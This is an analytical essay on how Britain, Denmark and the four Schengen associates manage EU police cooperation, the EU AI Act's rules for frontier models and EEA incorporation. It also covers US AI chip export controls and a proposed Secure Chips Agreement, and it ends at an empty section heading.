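Britain never joined Schengen's border-free area, but as an EU member it took part in some of Schengen's police cooperation. From 2015 its police could use the Schengen Information System (SIS), the shared database of alerts on wanted and missing people, stolen cars, firearms and identity documents. A Polish arrest alert could appear on a British officer's screen within seconds. Britain lost this access on 31 December 2020, when its transition out of the EU ended.

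A House of Lords committee found that British police consulted the Schengen Information System (SIS) 603 million times in 2019, or about 1.65 million times a day, according to UK Parliament's *Post-Brexit UK-EU security cooperation suboptimal, says Lords Committee*. In January 2021 a minister gave a lower total of 572 million, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Harris of Haringey* (2021), and explained that every time an officer checked a British police or border system, the computer also checked SIS and counted it. The minister had an interest in playing down the loss of access, but the explanation is correct. Most of these checks were automatic, so the total is a poor guide to how often one led to an arrest.

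The number of alerts that no longer arrive is a better measure. King (2026), in *A gap in Europe’s defences*, estimates that Britain now receives 90% fewer EU alerts on persons of interest, a loss of around 400,000 a year. Some of these alerts asked police to watch a terrorism suspect discreetly. The size of the fall is hard to dismiss, even though King, a British former EU commissioner for security, is arguing for a new alert system.

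Britain had to rely on Interpol and on direct contacts with individual countries. A 2021 House of Lords report found that Interpol's system delivered information in hours rather than seconds, according to Professional Security's *Interpol database no substitute for Schengen*. A French officer who had entered an alert in SIS now also had to send it through Interpol for Britain to see it, and had little reason to do so for every stolen passport.

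The British government has been building a replacement for SIS, the International Law Enforcement Alerts Platform (I-LEAP). According to the Home Office's *International Law Enforcement Alerts Platform (I-LEAP) Programme Accounting Officer Assessment* (2023), it would first give officers better connections to Interpol. The finance committee approved the second version of the full business case only in September 2022, 20 months after Britain lost SIS. The platform is also meant to exchange alerts directly with partner countries. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 international co-operation factsheet* describes powers to implement future agreements, such as one letting foreign authorities search a British "alert store". Britain can build its side of the system alone, but it needs the EU's agreement to receive EU alerts.

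The trade agreement of December 2020 preserved other data sharing, including exchanges of DNA, fingerprints, vehicle registrations and criminal records, and kept a form of extradition. British police were due to get near-instant answers from EU vehicle registers before the UK–EU summit of November 2026, starting in Northern Ireland, according to Police Professional's *UK police gain near-instant access to EU vehicle crime data* (2026). Such requests could previously take days or months.

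Britain has not regained access to SIS or the Eurodac fingerprint database. In a House of Lords debate on 15 June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Immigration* (2026), a minister said the government wanted to get back into SIS "as a matter of some urgency". The minister added that EU law currently forbids sharing Eurodac data with non-members such as Britain, so the EU would have to legislate first. At their summit on 20 November, Britain and the EU concluded agreements on food standards, emissions trading and a youth scheme, according to the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026), but none of these covers police databases.

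One peer objected in the June debate that countries outside Schengen do use SIS. Ireland does, but it is an EU member. Britain no longer belongs to the EU and does not apply the Schengen rules. It has wanted the data back for nearly six years, but the EU has not made an exception.

### Denmark and Europol

Denmark lost its membership of Europol, the EU's police agency, without voting to leave it. The country has an opt-out from EU law on justice and home affairs, which did not affect its membership under Europol's older rules. But a new regulation was due to bring Europol within the opt-out from 1 May 2017, so the Danish government asked voters on 3 December 2015 to replace the blanket opt-out with a right to choose which laws to join. In the referendum, 53.1% voted against. The Danish People's Party, which campaigned for a no, had told voters that Denmark could stay in Europol through a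 separate agreement.

Denmark got an agreement that fell short of staying in. The Danish prime minister and the presidents of the Commission and the European Council settled the outline in December 2016, and the parties signed the final text at the end of April 2017, just before the new regulation took effect. The EU set three main conditions.

- Denmark had to remain in the Schengen area.
- It had to apply the EU's directive on data protection in police work.
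- It had to accept the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice and a role for the EU's data protection supervisor in matters under the agreement.

Danish police kept much of what they needed from day to day. They still exchange information with Europol and post liaison officers to its headquarters in The Hague. They can no longer search its databases directly, so they send requests to Danish-speaking staff at Europol, who can run searches at any hour. Denmark also lost its vote on the agency's management board, where it now sits as an observer.

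Denmark lost much less than Britain. It had a substitute arrangement in place on the day its Europol membership ended, and its police kept access to SIS because it stayed in Schengen. Denmark was still an EU member and would accept the jurisdiction of the EU's court, so the EU could offer it close cooperation without setting a precedent for outsiders.

The Schengen condition also gave Denmark more to lose by leaving. If it left Schengen today, it would risk its Europol agreement as well as its open borders, just as Switzerland would lose Dublin. Searching a police database doesn't require open borders with Sweden and Germany. The EU chose to link the two, so part of the loss from leaving comes from how it wrote the agreements.

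### Obligations and pressure after leaving

A state that left Schengen would no longer be bound by its rules. If Switzerland left, it could repeal its 2019 gun law and issue visas to anyone it liked, and the EU would have no right under the association agreement to stop it. French guards would check travellers at the Swiss border, but only as they check arrivals from any country outside Schengen.

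The obligations that Denmark and Britain still have are conditions of the cooperation they wanted to keep. Denmark accepts the EU's court on Europol matters because it wants Europol's data. Britain's police cooperation with the EU would end if Britain left the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty behind the human rights court in Strasbourg. Either country could end its obligation by giving up the cooperation, but that would be politically difficult because no government wants to explain to voters why it stopped receiving alerts about terrorists.

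The EU can also apply pressure in unrelated areas. After Swiss voters backed immigration quotas in 2014 and the government declined to extend free movement to Croatia, the EU suspended talks on Swiss participation in its research and student exchange programmes. After the Brexit vote, the Commission proposed excluding Britain from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. King, a commissioner at the time, accepts part of the responsibility and now says the argument that Britain was not a trusted security partner was misguided.

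These measures hurt universities and aerospace companies, and Switzerland has good reason to fear more of them. But the EU only withheld access to its own programmes. It did not try to stop Switzerland or Britain from doing research or building satellites by themselves, or ask other countries to cut them off. A state that leaves Schengen therefore loses benefits and has to pay to replace them, but faces little else, whereas an AI treaty could authorise its members to act against a state that left.

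### What the EU would lose

A Swiss exit would be awkward for the EU because EU states surround Switzerland almost completely. Ecoplan estimated that border checks would cost these neighbours 290 to 910 million francs a year. Commuters living in those countries would lose time worth up to 3 billion francs a year in queues, and Ecoplan counted them among the main losers. Liechtenstein would have to guard a border with Switzerland that it has kept open for about a century. If Norway left, Sweden would get the long external border that Nordic governments worked hard to avoid.

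Police on both sides would also be worse off. A German alert about a stolen gun is less useful if Swiss officers can't see it, and German officers would no longer see Swiss alerts.

But some EU countries would gain. In Ecoplan's middle estimate, total income in the four large neighbours rises by 0.05%, because some commuters find work at home and some capital leaves Switzerland. Other Dublin states would no longer have to take back the asylum seekers whom Switzerland now returns to them. Overall, the EU would lose some convenience and security, with very little effect on its economy.

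This probably helps explain why the EU has let Switzerland miss deadlines without ending the agreement. Strict enforcement would have created queues at Basel and Geneva over measures Switzerland was about to accept anyway. But no associate has yet forced the EU to choose between its rules and an open border.

The British case suggests that the EU won't necessarily be lenient just because it would lose something too. EU police lost British alerts at the end of 2020, and several peers in the June 2026 debate argued that restoring the exchange would benefit both sides, but the EU has still kept SIS for states that accept its rules. Switzerland has a stronger bargaining position than Britain had, because closing an open border would cause immediate trouble for hundreds of thousands of EU residents. It could reasonably expect patience if it were late in adopting a rule, and perhaps a compromise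 if the rule were minor. It would be unwise to count on either if it refused something the EU regarded as essential to the outer border.

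## The EU AI Act in Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland

The four Schengen associates already face EU rules on frontier AI that they had no vote on. The EU adopted its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024. Schengen association does not cover the Act, but the EU expects Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to adopt it through the EEA agreement. Switzerland is outside the EEA and has no duty to adopt it. As of early December 2026, none of the four had made the Act part of its own law, though their companies had to follow it when selling AI products in the EU.

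### What the Act requires of the most capable models

Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models' failure or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Apertus, a public model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 6.3 ×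 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Apertus is at 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed the threshold in 2023, and the leading models are now far above it.

A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

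Developers of models with systemic risk have three main duties:

- to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find
- to report serious incidents without undue delay
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the Norwegian digital ministry's assessment on Europalov's tracking page for the Act, *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, national authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also appoint independent experts to examine a model. According to Europalov, a developer can object to an expert, but the Commission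 decides whether to withdraw the appointment.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Norway could not have demanded answers under the Act, which is not yet Norwegian law. Denmark's national authorities don't supervise these companies' models either, but the Danish government voted on the Act and has a seat on the board that advises the Commission about it.

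### How an EU law enters the EEA agreement

A new EU law binds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein only after they and the EU add it to the EEA Agreement. Adding a law like the AI Act takes six steps.

1. Relevance. The two sides decide whether the law falls within the agreement. The Commission did not mark its AI proposal as relevant to the EEA, but the Council did so in December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same conclusion in autumn 2023.
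2. Adaptations. Officials draft the changes needed to make the text work outside the EU. A typical one provides that "Member State(s)" also includes the EFTA states, as in a financial services decision published by the Council of the European Union. (EFTA is the European Free Trade Association, to which all four Schengen associates belong.)
3. Joint decision. The EEA Joint Committee, where the EU meets Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, adds the law to an annex. It decides by consensus, and its decisions bind the parties, according to the European Commission. The three states must speak with one voice, so Liechtenstein can hold up Norway.
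4. Parliamentary approval. If a law needs a parliament's consent, the state has six months to obtain it. Norway will need the Storting's consent for the AI Act.
5. National legislation. Norway and Iceland have to write the law into their own legislation. In Liechtenstein an EU regulation applies directly once the joint decision takes effect, though the country may still need a law that names the responsible authorities.
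6. Supervision. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which does for the three states much of what the Commission does for EU members, checks that they apply the law. It can take them to the EFTA Court.

EFTA (2025) distinguishes decision-shaping from "decision making", its term for incorporating the finished act. That term is rather generous, because although Norway can negotiate adaptations or withhold its agreement, the Norwegian digital ministry accepts that the country cannot otherwise change the text of an EU regulation.

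The ministry also thinks the Act's provisions on police work and criminal procedure fall outside the EEA, and said it would consider whether they are relevant to Schengen. If they were, Norway would have to accept them under the Schengen agreement, with its 30-day deadline and termination clause, and Switzerland would have a similar duty. The EU does not seem to consider them relevant to Schengen, since the Act's preamble lacks the paragraphs that normally identify a Schengen measure.

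### The problem of who supervises the developers

The Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models makes the AI Act harder to adapt to the EEA than most EU laws. The EEA has separate supervisors for its EU and EFTA sides, and the Norwegian constitution makes it difficult for Norway to give an institution it does not belong to authority over people in Norway. The ministry therefore concluded that the Joint Committee's decision must adapt the provisions on this power.

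Financial regulation offers a possible solution. For a binding decision on a bank in Norway, an EU financial supervisor prepares a draft and the EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts it. This formally respects the division, though the authority would probably find it hard to reject a draft on a subject that the EU supervisor knows much better.

The same solution would be simple to apply to an AI developer based in Oslo, but none of the leading developers is based in the three states. It would be harder to apply to an American company that offers one model in both Oslo and Paris, because two supervisors could then have authority over the model and might disagree about whether it is safe.

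Financial regulation is also a precedent for slow incorporation. The EU revised the rules for its financial supervisors in December 2019. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/735* (2026), dated 17 March, set out the EU's position on incorporating the revision. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) listed the finished incorporation decision in its May progress report, more than six years after the EU adopted the revision.

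### Where the Act stood in late 2026

The Joint Committee had not incorporated the AI Act by mid-November 2026, when Europalov last updated its page. In 2024 the Norwegian government asked its public management agency, DFØ, to recommend a structure for enforcing the Act, and DFØ published *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that August. A draft AI law followed in summer 2025, and the government planned to bring it into force in late summer 2026.

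It missed that date. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported in August that the government now hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending partly on its talks with the EU about adaptations. Karianne Tung, then the digital minister, stressed that Norway's existing laws on privacy, crime and copyright still applied to AI.

The EU had meanwhile postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, and Norway opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October, according to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026). Norway had still not adopted the Act itself. This delay had one advantage, because Norwegian companies did not have to prepare for deadlines that the EU then moved.

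Comments on the draft law were mostly about the details. In its consultation response (*Høringssvar*), the technology industry association TEK Norge accepted that Norway had little national discretion. The communications regulator, Nkom, expected Norwegian supervision to focus on high-risk systems and to reach general-purpose models only indirectly, for example when a company builds one into such a system.

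The Act does not bind Iceland or Liechtenstein either, because the EEA Joint Committee has not yet incorporated it into the EEA Agreement. Both can prepare legislation in the meantime, but neither appears to have a national law in force that applies the Act.

All three attend the European AI Board as observers without a vote. On the Board, representatives of the EU governments coordinate enforcement and advise the Commission. The Act gives seats only to EU members, so the three states have an interest in securing their place through the adaptations.

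Delays of this kind are normal in the EEA. On 8 April 2026, 595 EU acts were awaiting incorporation, although 214 of them had passed their EU compliance date less than six months before. The Data Governance Act, an EU law on sharing data, is a useful comparison because it is also recent and digital. The EU adopted it in May 2022, and the Joint Committee incorporated it in late 2025. By June 2026, the Storting had passed a law on the reuse of public data (Rikardsen and Gjersem, 2026, *Nytt rammeverk for tilgjengeliggjøring og viderebruk av offentlige data*). If the AI Act took as long, the Storting would pass the Norwegian law around mid-2028.

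A Commission representative criticised the backlog at a meeting in Vaduz in May, according to Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing for the Norwegian parliament. A few days later, ministers from both sides stressed the importance of bringing the AI Act into the EEA.

For frontier models, the delay probably matters less to people in Norway than to the Norwegian authorities. A developer that tests a model before selling it in Germany will usually offer the same tested model in Norway, but the authorities have no right under the Act to any of the incident reports. The threshold could cause a more awkward problem later. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the old number would remain in Norwegian law until the Joint Committee incorporated the change.

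### Article 102: suspending one part of the agreement

Article 102 of the EEA agreement applies when the two sides cannot agree on incorporating a law. The Joint Committee first assesses which part of an annex the law directly affects. It then has to find a solution, such as recognising a state's existing rules as equivalent, within six months of the law's referral to it or by the date the law takes effect in the EU, whichever is later.

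If the committee finds no solution, it can still decide to keep the affected part in force. Otherwise that part is provisionally suspended six months later. The parties must keep looking for a way to end the suspension, and people and companies keep the rights they have already acquired.

| | Refusing a Schengen measure | Failing to agree on an EEA law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the timetable | The EU's adoption of the measure | Referral to the Joint Committee |
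| Time to find a solution | 90 days after the refusal | At least six months |
| Further time before the consequences | Three months | Six months |
| What the state loses | The whole association | The affected part of an annex |

The EU's dispute with Iceland and Liechtenstein in 2007 concerned a 2004 directive on the right of EU citizens and their families to live in other member states. The EFTA side objected that the directive relied on EU citizenship, a concept the EEA agreement does not contain, and that it gave rights to family members from outside Europe, although the agreement does not cover immigration policy. The EU then started the Article 102 procedure, which put the existing EEA rules on free movement at risk.

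The Joint Committee incorporated the directive that December, replacing references to EU citizens with references to nationals of the EU and EFTA states. The parties also declared that the agreement covered neither EU citizenship nor immigration policy. This wording protected the EFTA states less than they might have hoped, because the EFTA Court later interpreted the directive broadly. In 2016 the court held that a Norwegian who had lived in Spain with her Gambian husband could rely on EEA law to bring him to Norway with her.

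In other cases the EU has waited. Its 2003 law on genetically modified food was still outside the EEA in May 2026. Stortinget's *Europautvalget informasjonspakke* (2024) records that the EU side had called it the most extreme example of the backlog. Yet the EU has not suspended the EEA's food rules over it. In practice, the penalty in Article 102 depends on whether somebody is prepared to start the timetable, although the text makes it look almost automatic.

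The EU has little reason to start the suspension procedure over the AI Act, since the Norwegian government wants to adopt the law quickly. If Norway did refuse, the consequences would depend largely on which rules the Joint Committee treated as affected. Suspending some rules on digital services might do Norway little harm. But the Act also builds on EU product rules for goods such as medical devices and machinery, and suspending those would make it harder for Norwegian manufacturers to sell in the EU. In either case, Norway would keep its access to the rest of the single market, so it could compare the consequences of refusing one law with those of adopting it, which it could not do when refusing a law under Schengen.

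### Switzerland chooses its own rules

On 12 February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and not to copy the AI Act. It wanted to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible, and to limit general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It also planned voluntary measures with industry. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025.

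The Swiss government told the justice ministry to prepare a draft bill for consultation by the end of 2026. A consultation normally lasts at least three months, so the bill could hardly reach parliament before 2027, and voters could request a referendum after that.

This plan includes no Swiss equivalent of the EU's frontier rules. The convention sets no training threshold, and a Swiss laboratory that trained a model ten times larger than Apertus and kept it in Switzerland would have no duty under the AI Act to report it.

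The Act applies to any company that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers a system outside the EU if people use its output in the EU. Once the relevant duties apply, a Zurich company must therefore comply if it sells recruitment software to an employer in Munich, or if it uses such software in Zurich to rank applicants for that employer. A non-EU developer of general-purpose models must generally also appoint a representative in the EU.

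The developers of Apertus took account of the Act's transparency duties from the start, even though Swiss law did not require them to. A Swiss company can avoid the Act by giving up its European customers, but few software companies would want to.

For now, Norwegian companies are in much the same position as Swiss ones, since they must also follow the Act when their systems are for use in the EU. Once the EEA Joint Committee incorporates the Act, a Norwegian company that sells only in Norway will have to comply, while a Swiss company that sells only in Switzerland will not. In return, Norway can expect the EU to treat it as part of one market for AI products. Switzerland would have to negotiate that, and it has reason to worry because it lost simplified access to the EU market for medical devices in 2021.

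### What the four states could influence

Norway sent the Commission a national position during the public consultation on the proposed Act in 2021. Nobody appears to have traced any provision of the final law to it. The position could hardly have affected the frontier rules, because the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added those rules during their negotiations, and the 10^25 threshold emerged only in the final weeks of 2023.

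Those negotiations show fairly well how much influence a vote gives a state. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for leaving such models largely to self-regulation. They did not get that, but the other member states had to take them seriously because together the three could come close to blocking the law. Norway could make no comparable threat, and it had no seat in the Council's working groups because the law was not a Schengen measure.

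The Norwegian parliament also came to the final text late. Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2024) shows that the digital minister was due to brief its European committee on the Act on 23 April 2024, more than four months after EU negotiators had agreed on the compromise.

The prospects of influence were better for the code of practice, a voluntary guide to how developers can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office invited contributions from companies, academics and civil society. Digi.no's *Kjøreregler for store KI-modeller* quotes Tung as saying in 2024 that Norwegians now had a chance to influence how the EU would handle these models. She was right that the process was open. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the work on the safety chapter, is a computer scientist from Canada, which has no vote in the EU and no association agreement like Norway's.

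A small state can use this route if it has experts in the subject. But the route mostly benefits individuals, so Norway's government gained no particular advantage from being in the EEA. EU governments could comment again when the AI Board assessed the finished code in 2025, but Norway could take part only as an observer.

Norway, Iceland and Switzerland have a vote on the European standards that spell out the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because their national standards bodies are full members of the organisations that write them. Norwegian companies have made little use of this. In June 2026 Standards Norway urgently asked them for comments on how Europe would use AI, but Røise (2026), in *Roper varsko om viktig høring*, found the country's technology sector quiet.

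In its yearly plan for European policy, *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (2026), the Norwegian government concedes that the difference between being an EU member and not being one has grown. It links this to a more difficult global situation and to the EU no longer keeping the single market separate from trade and customs policy, in which the EEA agreement gives Norway no direct part. It also notes that incorporating EU laws into the agreement has become more demanding because large packages mix laws that fall inside the agreement with laws that fall outside it. The AI Act mixes the two within a single law, since its rules on products fall inside the agreement and at least some of its rules on policing fall outside.

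On the evidence so far, the four states had little or no influence on which models the EU regulates. They had a better chance of influencing how developers should test those models, if they sent experts whom others wanted to hear. Their votes in the standards bodies cover high-risk products but not the training threshold or the duties attached to it.

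## Access to AI chips as a means of binding other states

Swiss companies follow the AI Act when they want EU customers. A frontier AI agreement could also use other states' need for advanced chips to bind them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain. These companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

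Governments that control the supply of AI chips can withhold the chips, the remote use of chips in someone else's data centre, or a model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training). The United States has written export rules on all three. A small country can do little to replace what it loses. Switzerland has spent millions to become less dependent on American technology companies, but Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* that many still consider real independence out of reach.

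### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three classes, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises.

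- Favoured countries. Eighteen American allies faced no cap on the chips they could import.
- Capped countries. About 120 countries could import chips up to a limit.
- Barred countries. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not import them at all.

BIS set the limits in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

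989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The cap for each country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. There were several ways to get more.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Basic cap for a country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Cap for a country whose government gave assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
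| Approved data-centre operator, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the technology.

BIS could also approve individual data-centre operators. According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025), the rule split an existing approval programme in two. One part let approved companies based in the United States and the favoured countries build data centres elsewhere, with no more than 7% of their total capacity in any one capped country. The other part was for companies based in the capped countries. CH++, a Swiss organisation that promotes science and technology, thought many of these companies would find the security requirements hard to meet.

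One approved operator could import more than six times the basic cap for its whole country. The cap therefore restricted imports less than it appeared to, if Washington was willing to approve the operator.

### Norway on the favoured list, Switzerland under the cap

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) listed the favoured countries. Norway was among them, but Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein were not. The list included only ten of the 27 EU members, so it divided both the EU and the Schengen area. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were on it, which left Iceland as the only Nordic country excluded. The same document had a heading for countries that had earned a higher cap by giving assurances, but no countries were listed under it.

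BIS did not explain why it left out particular countries. A scholar at Tufts University told Swissinfo that Switzerland's neutrality and absence from NATO made the country look as though it could be equally friendly to China. That may be part of the reason, but Ireland, which is also neutral and outside NATO, was on the list, while Iceland, a founding member of NATO, was not.

"We first need to understand the reasons for this," the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a newspaper, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. He wondered whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow Switzerland down.

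CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* warned that the cap would have a drastic effect. It calculated that the cap allowed about 16,500 of the newest chips, each roughly three times as powerful as an H100, and estimated that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60% of them. But the cap would have let Switzerland import enough chips in three years for the equivalent of four more machines like Alps, the national supercomputer, which has 10,752 chips that are each about as powerful as an H100. The centre that runs Alps said it had enough chips for now and was more worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032.

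The more immediate harm was to planning. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the technical university in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that his colleagues could not plan for the next five years without knowing whether their orders would arrive.

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments. The rule took effect the same day, and BIS then invited comments until 15 May, when exporters had to start complying. Norwegian and Swiss officials see a Schengen proposal while the text can still change, but even the favoured allies could comment publicly on this rule only once it was in force. American officials may have privately asked some governments for their views, but Parmelin's questions suggest that nobody had explained much to the Swiss.

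According to Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland's access to AI chips*, the Swiss economics secretariat, SECO, opened talks with the American authorities and hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to seek full access to the chips. Switzerland has a treaty right to speak in Schengen's Mixed Committee, but it had no such right in Washington.

### From the withdrawal to the remote-access rule

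The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it was withdrawing the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. According to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*, the Commerce Department considered the policy counterproductive and badly designed, and planned to negotiate with countries individually.

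Switzerland no longer had a cap, though it is impossible to say whether the lobbying helped, since the new administration had its own reasons for dropping the policy. Norway lost a privilege that had no practical value, because the caps on other countries had not yet taken effect.

No general system of country caps appears to have replaced the rule. Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal* describes a later American draft that would have made foreign buyers ask the Commerce Department for authorisation, with more scrutiny of larger orders. The measures that did follow mainly targeted China. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even outside China, according to *US moves to close potential AI chip sales loophole* (2026).

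Chinese developers could still rent time on chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Data centre operators outside the United States and China must therefore consider American rules when they choose their customers.

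In a May 2026 paper on the AI summit planned for 2027, the Swiss government's communications office, BAKOM (2026), cited American chip controls as an example of measures that threaten to deepen polarisation between states.

### Norway in Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile been building Pax Silica, a group of friendly suppliers and buyers that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

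Norway joined Pax Silica on 6 May 2026. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) says membership may give Norwegian companies better access to advanced technology. The government also expected closer political dialogue. The United States had its own reasons for wanting Norway to join, according to Banjo's *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, mentioned Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, and its reserves of critical minerals.

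Norway signed the Pax Silica declaration seven weeks before the EU did, whereas in Schengen it follows rules that the EU has already adopted. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) dates the EU's signature to 25 June.

The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026) lists 21 members, and none of the other three associated states is among them. ITIF's later count is higher, so one of the three may have joined without attracting much attention.

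It is unclear how much say Norway has in the group. Helberg told the Hudson Institute that the United States would set up working groups to draw on each partner's expertise, which sounds a little like the expert meetings in Schengen. However, there is no sign of a voting procedure or a right to see draft American export rules. Norwegian officials may get a useful hearing in the working groups, but they have no equivalent of the 1999 agreement to invoke if American officials stop listening.

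In November 2026 the United States and nine partners from the group, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories, and Norway is not among them. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). If only signatories may attend the working groups, Norway will miss the discussions most likely to lead to new controls.

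### The Secure Chips Agreement

The Diffusion Rule made access to AI chips depend mostly on a country's relationship with the United States. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes making it depend instead on how a country regulates frontier AI. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that lack safeguards approved by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

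In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier training and help monitor them. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply. Phones and ordinary computers would be unaffected, since the restricted chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and colleagues.

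To qualify, a state would sign a commitment that others could verify, bring its domestic rules into line with the safeguards and track its advanced chips. A state that failed to meet these conditions could not buy the chips in bulk, but the others could reassess it once it had corrected the failure. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date so quickly that a state gains little by stockpiling them.

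The agency would probably grow out of the AI summits and the international network of government AI safety institutes. Belfield thinks it is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. Belfield's list of the network's members includes none of the four Schengen associates, so they could well end up applying standards that others drafted. The proposal leaves open whether the agency or the exporting states would make the final decision on compliance. This could matter more to Switzerland than the wording of the standards, because an exporting state may have commercial or diplomatic reasons to judge it non-compliant.

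Switzerland might have trouble qualifying in any case, since it plans no frontier rules of its own. No Swiss developer is known to have trained a model above the EU's threshold, but Belfield also worries about "compute havens", countries that attract developers by leaving their data centres unregulated. Exporters could reasonably ask what would stop Switzerland from becoming one. Norway would find it easier to show that it had suitable rules once the AI Act became part of its law.

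Withholding chips is the last of four phases in the plan. The participating states would start with a registry of advanced chips, which might require reports from only six companies. Random audits would follow, and then security features built into the chips. One feature would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which gives the maximum distance it could be from the sender. Another would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed certificate from an outside party.

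The certificate would make the penalty much harsher. Under an ordinary export ban, a state keeps the chips it has and falls behind over several years, which leaves time to negotiate. If someone abroad could switch the chips off, a hospital or bank that relied on them might lose service the same day. Belfield proposes the feature mainly to deter smuggling, but a state considering the agreement would want strict limits on its use.

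Belfield discusses three objections. Buyers would have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find methods that need fewer of them. China might regard the agreement as hostile. Like the nuclear treaty, the agreement would also divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not, which could annoy large importers such as Saudi Arabia.

Belfield replies to the smuggling objection that existing export controls already create the same incentives. On China, Belfield points out that the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access, which current controls do not. On inequality, Belfield says critics have to accept that American controls already affect the whole world and are likely to last. This answer is weaker, because it gives a state a good reason to sign but doesn't show that the division is fair.

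### Certifying whole jurisdictions

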